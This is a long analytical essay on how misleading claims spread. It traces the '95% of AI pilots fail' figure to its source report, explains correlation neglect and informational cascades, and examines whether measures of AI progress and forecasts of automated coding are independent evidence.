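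Applying this procedure to the energy claim leads from dozens of news articles to one academic paper, and then to a remark and an old blog post. *Micropublications* proposes a shared digital format that would link each published claim to its supporting citations, data and methods, so others wouldn't have to repeat such searches.

A second person should check some of the decisions, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a sentence supports a claim. Greenberg concedes that it is open to interpretation whether a few affected fibres in two patients "confirm" the belief about β amyloid.

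Tracing a claim can't show why people distorted it. Greenberg accepts that invention may be deliberate or negligent, and he thinks many authors may not have known about the critical experiments, which no review article mentioned. Negative results also tend to disappear without anyone hiding them, because the researchers who found them have little more to write about them.

Citation analysis also cannot show that a claim is false. Greenberg did no experiments on whether β amyloid injures muscle, and specialists were still debating the disease years later. In 2015, Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues argued in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* that the inflammation comes before the degeneration.

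A badly cited number can turn out to be too low. In 2019, Emma Strubell and her colleagues estimated that an automated search for the best language model design, an unusually demanding procedure, could emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes. Journalists and others came to treat this as the footprint of training AI models in general. That was badly wrong, since the same paper's estimate for one training run was 26 pounds, compared with 626,155 pounds for the search. But the emissions Meta has since reported for training its Llama 3 models are over 40 times the five-car figure.

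## The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail

The news stories that spread the claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail all rely on one report from July 2025, *The GenAI Divide*. In it, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why businesses had spent an estimated $30–40 billion on generative AI, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, with little to show for it. They called their findings preliminary. By late August the 95% figure was in headlines around the world, and some journalists were linking it to a fall in technology shares.

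### Who asked whom about what

The report came from Project NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab and develops infrastructure for AI agents. Wiblin (2026), who examined the report for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes its four authors as an MIT professor, an MIT postdoctoral fellow, a product manager at Microsoft and a startup founder. The only reviewer named in the report, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of its authors.

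Between January and June 2025 the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They asked executives how many generative AI pilots (trial projects) they had launched since January 2024 and how many of those were now deployed at scale. The answers would have given a success rate for pilots, but the report omits them. Challapally and colleagues concede that they "lack precise data on total initiative volumes".

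The report defines success in more than one way. Next to its main chart, it defines a successful tool as one that users or executives described as "causing a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (P&L is profit and loss). In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and the researchers measured financial returns six months after the pilot. The summary gives 5% both as the share of organisations whose custom tools reached production and as the share of pilots "extracting millions in value". A tool that staff use every day but whose benefits nobody has measured would have reached production without meeting the appendix's definition.

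### From 60% to 5%

The chart shows the share of organisations that reached each stage. The last column here, which isn't in the report, shows successful implementations divided by pilots.

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Implemented, as a share of piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

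Four in five organisations had never piloted a custom tool, and the 95% figure includes all of them as failures. Among those that had run a pilot, the success rate was 5/20, or 25%. Challapally and colleagues did calculate the rate this way for chatbots, reporting that about 83% went from pilot to implementation, but for custom tools they reported a "95% failure rate".

The 25% counts organisations, so it isn't a success rate for pilots either. If 20 organisations each ran five pilots, and five organisations had one success each, a quarter of the organisations would have succeeded but only 5 of the 100 pilots. The 95% headline could therefore be true, but the chart can't show that it is. Some of the pilots counted as failures may still have been running.

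According to the report, tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. The overall rate would then have to be between 33% and 67%, so neither 5% nor 25% fits. But the table with these figures is headed "% of Deployments", which suggests that they may instead be each approach's share of the successful deployments.

### How many organisations the 5% represents

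A note above the chart attributes its figures to "individual interviews" and warns that sample sizes vary by category. The 5% is therefore most likely a share of the 52 interviews, but the report never confirms this. Two organisations out of 52 would be 3.8% and three would be 5.8%, so the figure fits only if the researchers rounded to the nearest multiple of five. They may have, since all six percentages in the chart are multiples of five. The figure would also fit the survey, since eight of its 153 respondents would be 5.2%.

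If the base was 52 and three organisations succeeded, the statistical uncertainty is large. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the true success rate p at which a random sample of 52 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing three or fewer successes:

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(52, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵²⁻ᵏ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.16

Here C(52, k) is the number of ways to choose k organisations from 52. The same calculation for three or more successes gives the lower end, so the interval is roughly 1% to 16%. With two successes it would be 0.5% to 13%. The corrected figure of 25% is even less certain. If about ten organisations had run pilots and three had succeeded, the interval for their success rate would be 7% to 65%.

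These intervals require a random sample, and this sample wasn't random. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organisations willing to discuss their AI projects may differ from those that declined, and that six months may be too short to judge complex systems. They say they calculated confidence intervals "where applicable", but the report doesn't include any.

### The separate claim of "zero return"

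The report opens by claiming that "95% of organizations are getting zero return", which is stronger than anything in the chart. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, read the report several times without finding where this claim came from. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, Werbach (2025) points out that the researchers asked executives whether they had seen a measurable return but never reported the answers. The 5% figure for custom tools can't replace those answers, because a tool that brings no "marked and sustained" benefit may still bring some benefit.

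The claim also holds only if we ignore the 40% of organisations that had implemented chatbots. Challapally and colleagues argue that chatbots mainly help individuals and don't improve profits. That is possible, and it fits Chen and Stratton's finding that coding gains only partly reached firms' output. But a company may have had more than zero return even if the benefit hasn't appeared in its accounts. One of the executives interviewed complained that nothing fundamental had changed, but also mentioned that his company now processed some contracts faster.

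### The headlines

The figure reached a wide audience on 18 August 2025 through *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), a Fortune newsletter with the headline claim that "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". Estrada had interviewed Challapally. She wrote that about 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", a standard of success that doesn't appear in the report, and that the research rested on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The report lists 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. The 153 survey responses may have become 150 interviews, but nothing in the report corresponds to 350 employees. She also wrote that in-house tools succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchased ones, but the report gives success rates of 33% for in-house tools and 67% for purchased ones, or about half as often. Three days later her colleague Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that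 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, repeated the larger sample and the "one-third as often" comparison.

Few readers could check the 95% claim against the report. Werbach looked for the report but found a request form, which he filled in and received nothing. Raynovich (2025) also complained about the form in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*.

News outlets came to use the 95% figure to describe different things. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) and Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) referred to investments instead of pilots in their headlines. By 1 September, Fortune's *Tech stocks head south as investors see that growth in AI may* (2025) was reporting that 95% of companies had yet to see a return. Reuters (2025) described a study of "many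 tech companies" that struggled to make money from AI, although the report was mostly about businesses that use the technology.

Sanders, in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines Everyone is Talking*, lists several more headlines, including "MIT Says 95% Of Enterprise AI Fails" from Forbes, and argues that none of them matched the findings. That is too hard on the journalists, because much of the confusion was in the report itself. Axios had "zero returns for 95% of companies", which is very close to the report's first sentence. Challapally and colleagues applied the 5% to organisations, to pilots and to custom tools, so two journalists could both copy the report accurately and still contradict each other.

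### The fall in technology shares

Estrada's story appeared at 6:54 on a Monday morning, before the American stock market opened. Judging by closing prices, the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, barely moved that day. On Tuesday it fell 1.5%, with the chipmaker Nvidia down 3.5% and the software company Palantir down 9.4%. On Wednesday it lost another 0.7%.

Fortune's own journalists drew some of the firmest connections between the report and the fall in tech stocks. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, wrote that the sell-off "appeared to be sparked in part" by the report, and according to Kahn's headline, it spooked investors. A third Fortune journalist, Nusca (2025), was less sure, writing in *Just don't call it an AI bubble* that the finding might have started to sink in, "or maybe it's just a small correction".

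News agency reporters gave the study a smaller role in the fall in share prices, or none. Choe (2025), in *Palantir, Nvidia and other AI stars dim as Wall Street pulls further*, an Associated Press report on Tuesday's fall, doesn't mention the study and points to criticism that share prices had risen too far. The Star's *Nasdaq tumbles as Jackson Hole jitters hit tech stocks* (2025) attributes the same fall to investors waiting for a speech on interest rates by Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve. On Wednesday the head of global equities at UBS Global Wealth Management mentioned the study. The Associated Press story, printed in Marshall Independent's *Wall Street steadies after Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars trim their* (2025), called it "one possible contributor" and suggested that high prices might be the larger factor. One trade site ran an earlier version, AP's *Nvidia,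 Palantir and Other AI Stars Keep Falling Sharply* (2025), under the subheading "A warning from an MIT study could be the cause," which left out high prices.

Reuters' *Nasdaq slides again as AI jitters rattle tech investors* (2025) includes explanations of the slide from seven market professionals, none of whom mentioned the MIT study. They cited profit-taking, Powell's speech, a new release from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, a reorganisation at Meta, and a warning from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that investors were overexcited about AI.

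Palantir fell the most, and Fortune (2025) linked its drop to a more specific cause. On the same Monday as Estrada's story, Citron Research, an investment firm that bets against shares it considers overpriced, published *OpenAI at $500B Puts Palantir at $40* (2025), which argued that even $40 a share would be generous.

On Friday Powell signalled that he was open to cutting interest rates. The Nasdaq rose 1.9% that day, which RTTNews (2025) attributed to his speech. The index recovered three-quarters of the 2.4% it had lost between Monday's close and Thursday's. One of the seven professionals had predicted on Wednesday that a hint of a rate cut would reverse the fall "pretty quickly".

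The study probably contributed to the fall, since money managers were talking about it. But nobody has separated its effect from that of the other news that week, and too much happened at once to do so from daily prices. Monday's calm is slight evidence against a large effect, though the story needed time to spread. The whole fall over Tuesday and Wednesday was 2.1%, and the study's share of it was probably much smaller. Kahn's interpretation, that investors were already looking for reasons to sell and found one in the headline, seems the most sensible.

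### MIT's name

The 95% figure gained credibility from its association with MIT, which had not checked or endorsed the claim. Fortune (2025) called the report a "sweeping new MIT study", and most people who repeated the number credited it to MIT. Wiblin admits that he did too, and that he had pictured a peer-reviewed paper from the university's business school.

MIT's connection to the report was real but limited. The report's senior MIT author works on AI and imaging for health and sustainability, according to the MIT Technology Review biography *Ramesh Raskar*, and those fields have little to do with business surveys. A disclaimer on the report's second page attributes the views to the authors alone. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar, who investigated the figure with Hannah Petrovic, asked MIT whether it was correct to call the report MIT research. In December 2025, four months after the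 headlines, the university's head of media relations replied that MIT investigators had been involved but that it was "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work".

MIT has responded much more bluntly to another widely discussed AI paper. The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot* reports that the university asked a preprint server to mark that paper as withdrawn. MIT had concluded that the paper's data could not be trusted, whereas nobody has shown that NANDA's interviews were not genuine. Still, MIT could easily have issued a short public statement in August saying that the NANDA report was an unreviewed draft, which would have helped readers judge how much weight to give the university's name.

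Challapally and colleagues also had an interest in the conclusion. MIT Media Lab's *NANDA* describes the project's goal as an internet in which billions of AI agents work together, and names Raskar as its principal investigator. Challapally and colleagues conclude that existing tools fail because they don't learn or remember, recommend agents that do, and name NANDA among the frameworks that will help decide which vendors succeed. Their survey only partly supports that explanation. Two-thirds of executives wanted tools that learn from feedback, but the most common reason given for pilots failing to grow was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about the quality of the AI's output. Estrada and Kahn both repeated the reassuring message that model quality wasn't the main problem.

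Kahn warned that NANDA might gain from suggesting that current methods don't work, but he saw no sign that it had skewed its results. This possible interest is a reason to check the data, but nobody outside the project can do that until the researchers release them.

### The published inquiries

Werbach, Azhar and Petrovic, and Wiblin all concluded that the report can't support its headline, for partly different reasons. Werbach, writing in the week of the sell-off, focused on the missing evidence for "zero return" and called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report. He also warned that not having shown that most AI projects fail doesn't show that they succeed.

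In January 2026, Azhar and Petrovic did the most to establish where the report came from, and they noticed that its denominators keep changing. Their own numbers are less reliable. They put the failure rate for 49 failures out of 52 at between 86.5% and 100%, although the three successes rule out 100%. They also suggest that about 85% of organisations had no clearly measurable effect on profit, but they don't show how they calculated that figure.

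Wiblin's video, recorded in February 2026, makes the boldest case. He is right about the 25%, the inflated sample and the uncertainty, but several of his other claims go further than the report allows:

- **"A quarter of custom applications of AI rapidly turn a profit."** The quarter refers to organisations and not to applications. A tool could also count as a success by raising productivity without any profit, and all it needed was a favourable remark from a user or an executive. Wiblin calls this bar extremely high, but as a standard of proof it is low.
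- **Success "within six months".** The six months come from the appendix and start after the pilot. The chart's definition of success has no time limit.
- **"Almost all workers" use AI tools "somewhere between regularly and constantly".** Challapally and colleagues do write that almost everyone used a language model in some form for work. But they found regular use by workers at over 90% of companies, which doesn't show how many people in each company were regular users. In writing, Wiblin turns this into regular use by "over 90% of staff". His mistake is understandable, because a chart label in the report makes the same slip.
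- **The report "wasn't publicly available anywhere" when the story went viral.** It was hard to get, but Virtualization Review was quoting its text on 19 August, and Azhar and Petrovic found from the Internet Archive that it was on MIT's website from 18 August to 16 September. We Count's *The GenAI Divide* links to another copy, in a news site's folder for August 2025.
- **The report "moved the Nasdaq".** Elsewhere in the same video Wiblin says it contributed to the sell-off, which is easier to defend.

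Sanders also misdescribed the report, writing that it never mentioned agents, when agents are its main recommendation. People who correct a famous number are retelling it too, and they can make the same kinds of error as those who spread it.

### Other surveys of abandoned pilots

The report's defenders can argue that it was roughly right, because other surveys also found that many AI pilots fail. Kahn cites two. Capgemini, a consulting firm, found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. He notes that neither finding had hurt the stock market. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), from another consultancy, found that 31% of companies' priority uses of AI had reached full production, and that one initiative in four was achieving the growth returns companies expected.

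These figures measure different things. A pilot may not have reached production because the company abandoned it or because the work is still under way, and a project can disappoint its sponsors and still earn money. The share in production in ISG's survey had doubled in a year, which suggests that some apparent failures were just slow. Consultancies that sell advice on AI also have an incentive to find that companies struggle without that advice.

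Even so, the surveys consistently show that a large share of AI projects in this period stalled or fell short. That conclusion hardly depends on the NANDA report. But the report is the only evidence for the claim that 95% of companies got nothing from generative AI, and it provides very little support for it.

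## Why repetition is mistaken for independent evidence

Fortune, Forbes and Axios all repeated the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, which came from a single report. A reader who saw all three stories might have thought the claim had three sources, but if the report was wrong, so were the stories. Reading several stories can help someone work out what a report claimed, since one journalist may avoid another's mistake, but it can't show whether the claim is true.

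### How much repeated reports are worth

Take a reader whose belief rises from 20% (odds of 0.25) to 43% on seeing a chart with a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose the reader then finds two articles about the chart and treats each as new evidence:

0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

Odds of 6.75 correspond to a probability of 87%. The reader has gone from doubtful to fairly confident without learning anything new.

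Many reports are neither copies nor fully separate studies. Suppose n reports estimate the same quantity, each with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. If r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 they are identical. The average of the reports has this variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent reports would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

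m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty reports with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore equivalent to 20 / 18.1, or about 1.1, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 20 reports to the equivalent of 6.9 independent ones, and a thousand to fewer than 10.

### The illusion of consensus

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people notice the difference between several sources and one source repeated. In their first experiment, 240 Americans read made-up news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each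 side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

The table shows how much higher the first two groups' ratings were than the third group's, in this experiment and four later ones. The effect sizes in brackets are the differences divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

| Experiment | Four separate sources | One source cited four times | Gap |
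|---|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 (0.74) | +13 (0.61) | 2 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 (0.55) | +11 (0.50) | 1 |
| Japan again, recalling the sources before rating | +14 (0.61) | +11 (0.51) | 3 |
| Japan again, only people who had called separate sources more believable | +20 (1.05) | +14 (0.67) | 6 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | +23 (0.95) | +4 (0.17) | 19 |

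Only the bear experiment found a statistically significant gap between four sources and one source cited four times. In the other four experiments, the single source was almost as persuasive. Inattention doesn't explain this, because most people could pick out the names they had seen from a list. The six-point gap in the fourth experiment is harder to interpret, because the comparison involved only about 80 people and could easily have missed a real difference. When Yousif and colleagues left out the most extreme ratings in the third experiment, people gave the single source somewhat less credit than the four sources.

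Readers can sensibly give a repeated source some extra weight, because if four journalists all chose to quote the same economist, perhaps she is the best one. The student essays were meant to weaken this explanation, since students can't judge economic foundations well, but readers may still have thought the students had picked the most convincing source.

The bear experiment shows that people can discount repetition when they understand where the information came from. People know that one witness's account is still only one account when many newspapers quote it. Claims about how fast AI is improving are more like claims about Japan's economy, because nobody can settle them by direct observation.

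### When people do notice

Later researchers made the sources easier to tell apart. *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2022) describes an experiment by Desai, Xie and Hayes in which people read social media posts about a fictitious election. Four posts predicted that the same candidate would win, and cited either one polling company or four different ones. People were more convinced by four polls than by one poll repeated. They could easily see that a second poll means asking more voters, whereas two economists may have relied on the same statistics. Some people in the Japan experiment may therefore have doubted that the four experts were independent. That would explain why people gave four experts so little extra credit, but not why repeating one expert's claim added 13 points.

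Alister and colleagues then tried 12 real topics, such as whether narcissists are more politically engaged. When posters shared news stories and added their own opinions, it made no difference to readers whether they had all shared the same story or four different ones. Readers took independence into account only in a third experiment, where posters discussed the original source and made clear that it had shaped their views.

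The number of repetitions matters too. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people one post for and one against genetically modified crops, followed by nine more in favour, in batches of three. After the first batch, confidence had risen about equally whether the posts cited one expert or several. It then kept rising for people who saw new experts but levelled off for those who saw the same one. A second experiment with posts against the crops had a similar result. Readers may therefore count the first few repeats of a story as extra evidence before further repeats stop adding to their confidence.

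People also differ in whether they give more weight to independent agreement. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* reports an experiment in which 78 American adults judged 60 real claims, and most were insensitive to whether the people who agreed had used the same sources. Connor Desai and colleagues put the share who consistently favoured independent agreement at 23%.

### Correlation neglect

It is hard to say exactly how wrong people were in those experiments, because nobody could calculate the right answer. The task in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) does have a right answer that can be calculated. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each made an independent estimate, but participants saw only computer A's directly. Three intermediaries each averaged A's estimate with one other computer's and reported the result,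 much as newspapers combine the same agency story with some reporting of their own.

In one round, A's estimate was 12 and the other computers' were 9, 10 and 0, so the intermediaries reported 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants could recover each hidden estimate by doubling the report and subtracting 12. Averaging all four original estimates gives 7.75. Averaging the four numbers on the screen gives about 9.9, because A's estimate then makes up 62.5% of the answer instead of 25%. The true number in that round was 10, so the wrong method came closer. Over many rounds, however, it is only about as accurate as averaging 2.3 independent estimates instead of four.

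Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0, for the correct calculation, to 1, for ignoring the overlap completely. The median score was 0.68, compared with 0.05 in a group that saw the four original estimates. Participants had a diagram showing who reported what, and had answered test questions about it. Tripling the payment for accuracy barely changed the result (0.65), and people didn't improve over ten rounds, although they received no feedback. But in a simpler version of the task, the median fell to zero. People seem to have trouble spotting the overlap and correcting for it, which is harder with news because readers have no diagram of who reported what.

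The error also affected prices when Enke and Zimmermann had 288 people trade assets whose value was the number in the container. Prices rose too far when A's estimate was high compared with the others, and fell too far when it was low. In a 2013 version of their paper, they also gave people two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts of German economic growth, and people again counted the shared information twice.

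### How a cascade begins

Repetition can mislead even people who reason correctly. In an *informational cascade*, it makes sense for each person to copy earlier people, whatever their own information suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how cascades arise when people decide in turn and see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them.

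Suppose editors decide one after another whether to report a finding as sound. The finding is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each editor has a private clue, such as a friend's opinion, that is right 70% of the time.

1. The first editor has a favourable clue and runs the story.
2. The second can tell that the first had a favourable clue. If her own is also favourable, she runs the story. If it isn't, the two clues cancel out and she tosses a coin. Suppose she runs it.
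3. The third has an unfavourable clue. Two editors in a row would run the story 59.5% of the time if the finding were sound and 19.5% if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of 3.05. His own clue has a ratio of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. The odds are 1 × 3.05 × 0.43 = 1.31, a probability of 57%, so he runs the story too.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have run it with either clue, so his decision tells her nothing. She is in the same position as he was and also copies, as does everyone after her.

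A hundred editors who have run the story provide a ratio of only 3.05, not much more than the 2.33 from one favourable clue. The formula from Bikhchandani and colleagues gives a 25% chance that a group of editors who decide one after another will settle on the wrong answer, only slightly better than the 30% for a single editor. If 21 editors decided separately and then voted, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

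The third editor's choice is reasonable, since he has a 57% chance of being right if he copies and only 43% if he follows his own clue. Copying makes sense when earlier people knew more than you or had evidence you can't get, and made up their minds separately. Their choices become less informative once they have started copying one another. His copying hurts later editors, who never learn about his clue. If he printed his doubts alongside the story, they could use them, and enough contrary clues would eventually change the group's decision.

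In the model, modest new public evidence can also end a cascade, because everyone knows how little information started it. Correlation neglect would make real cascades harder to end, since people who think a hundred editors checked the story will want much stronger evidence against it. According to Richardson et al. (2025), the evidence on whether people guard against cascades is mixed.

### Do measures of AI progress confirm one another?

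People also defend METR's chart with measures from other organisations. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January 2026 update, compares METR's faster recent trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, and finds that ECI also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration of 90% in April 2024 for ECI and 40% that October for METR's horizon, and calls the two consistent despite the difference in size.

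Some of the apparent agreement is double counting. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four metrics, and one of those three was METR's time horizon. A reader who counts that analysis and METR's chart as two separate findings has counted METR's data twice. Readers also can't reliably tell whose data an organisation is using from the organisation's name. According to Globaia, the benchmark trend in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic came from Anthropic's own version of ECI.

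The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides better evidence, because it runs its own tests of models on cybersecurity tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models could do with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. AISI considers its latest results close to METR's. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on a single release.

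Other researchers have applied METR's method to cybersecurity. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a doubling time of about five months across five benchmarks. A later Lyptus Research study, which worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

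To judge what a second result adds, it helps to ask which mistakes in the first one it could have exposed.

| Later work | What is new | What it shares with METR's original chart |
|---|---|---|
| News article about the chart | Nothing | Everything |
| ErnestScribbler's reanalysis | Statistical method | Tasks, human times and model runs |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 73 tasks and most of the model runs | Most tasks, and METR's way of timing people |
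| Lyptus Research's study | Field and human experts | Method and leading companies' models |
| AISI's cyber horizons | Field, testers and human experts | Use of human times, and leading companies' models |
| ECI | Many benchmarks, combined without human times | Leading companies' models, and tasks that are easy to score |

Only the first row is pure restatement. A reanalysis can catch a faulty calculation but not a task that was timed badly. The cybersecurity studies are real but partial replications. If METR's contractors happened to be slow, there is no reason to expect AISI's experts to be equally slow. But AISI has only a few human completion times for its six longest tasks, and METR also has the least data on its longest tasks.

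All the measures use models from the same few companies. That is fine for tracking how fast those models are improving, but one unusually good release can raise every measure at once. Epoch AI links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. ECI and METR's time horizon may both reflect that one change. Their agreement is good evidence that the change happened, but weaker evidence that the faster pace will last.

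Test conditions can also affect whether results agree. A model's token budget limits how much text it can read and write during a task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that raising the budget to 50 million tokens cut the estimated doubling time from 67–91 days to 40–50 days, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Two teams could therefore get similar doubling times partly because they chose similar budgets.

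The r in the formula is the correlation between benchmarks' errors, so the correlation between their scores can't be used in its place. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median score correlation of 0.73, or 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Accurate benchmarks would also rank models similarly if they measured the same underlying ability.

Suppose METR's horizon, AISI's horizon and ECI each support a claim with a likelihood ratio of 3, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Together they are then worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5 independent measures. If the errors follow a bell curve and the three results are the same, the combined ratio is 3^1.5, or 5.2. The reader who started at 20% would reach 57%, compared with 43% if the measures were copies and 87% if they were independent.

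The right value of r depends on the claim. These measures have fairly different weaknesses as evidence that models are rapidly improving at well-defined technical tasks, so their agreement adds a good deal of support for that claim. But r is probably close to 1 for the claim that models are improving as fast at ordinary work, because relying on tasks that are easy to score could bias all three measures in the same way. Another trial like METR's developer trial would add more evidence about ordinary work than another benchmark would.

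## From a trend line to a forecast

METR's chart ends at the latest model METR has tested. To get from there to a claim such as "AI will automate AI research by 2028", a forecaster has to add four assumptions:

1. The trend continues at a known rate.
2. The time horizon keeps its meaning for tasks much longer than those METR has timed.
3. Success on the benchmark carries over to real work.
4. Some particular horizon stands for the outcome, such as a company no longer needing human researchers.

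The chart is evidence about the trend, but the other three assumptions need separate evidence. A forecast can be wrong about any of them even if the line keeps rising.

### The distance to a work month

In its January note, METR counts a month of work as 167 hours and dates that horizon to 2030 if the long-run trend holds. Since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older tasks, 16 hours is a sensible place to start. The number of doublings left is:

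log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4

At the original seven months per doubling, that takes about 24 months. At the 3.6 months reported in November 2026, it takes about 12.

An error in the starting point also changes the forecast date. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than the distance from 16 hours to a work month. The date also depends on the required success rate. Because 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a forecast for 80% success must add 2 to 2.6 doublings, or seven to nine months at the fast rate and 14 to 18 at the slow one.

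The trend line is worth extending because it has fitted well so far. METR found that an exponential curve matched models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects curves that level off, because it has seen no slowdown and tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. That is a fair reason not to draw a ceiling, but it also means the data can't be used to predict when growth will stop. The data also leave the growth rate uncertain, since Epoch AI found that several faster-than-exponential curves fit the data since 2023 well.

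The meaning of a one-month horizon is less clear. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Most people's working month includes both kinds of work, along with meetings and dealing with other people's mistakes. A model with a one-month horizon might therefore do some employees' work in an afternoon and be unable to do other employees' work at all. Successive increases in the horizon by the same multiple may also not be equally hard, and Nguyen and Fithian found that they weren't, even within the range METR has already measured.

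### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI could take over AI research and then surpass people. Its time-horizon curve was steeper than exponential, meaning each doubling took less time than the one before.

There is a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, and METR accepts it. An AI that could do everything people can would have no task length at which it failed half the time, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. But METR points out that there is little data on how sharply growth will speed up.

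A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the best model had an 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026, and the goal is a work year of about 2,000 hours, which is 11 doublings away. The first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes d times as long as the one before it. The total in months is:

4 × (1 − d¹¹) / (1 − d)

| Length of each doubling | Total time | Date reached |
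|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last (d = 0.9) | 27 months | May 2028 |
| Always four months | 44 months | October 2029 |
| 10% longer than the last (d = 1.1) | 74 months | April 2032 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Nobody could reliably spot a 10% difference between consecutive doublings in METR's data, because the estimate for a single model can easily be off by a factor of two.

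The AI Futures Model, which the group released around the end of 2025, includes a parameter of this kind called the Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor. The model applies it to effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. In the model, AI also speeds up research as it improves. One of the model's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep using for coding even if the alternative to giving it up were laying off all its human software engineers. According to METR's January note, changing this one parameter can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

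The group's first revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), relied heavily on METR's chart and called the time-horizon trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder, the date by which he thought it had an even chance of arriving, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Some of the reasons were weaker than others. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because Time Horizon 1.1 showed a faster trend than the original suite, though that difference came largely from the new tasks. He also lowered his 80% horizon requirement for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from the forecast, but the chart cannot confirm his judgment about the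 threshold.

### Forecasting from uplift

By August the group thought its use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about how much growth will accelerate. They now preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

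log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo took as roughly a lower bound from METR's follow-up trial, the same formula would give spring 2030.

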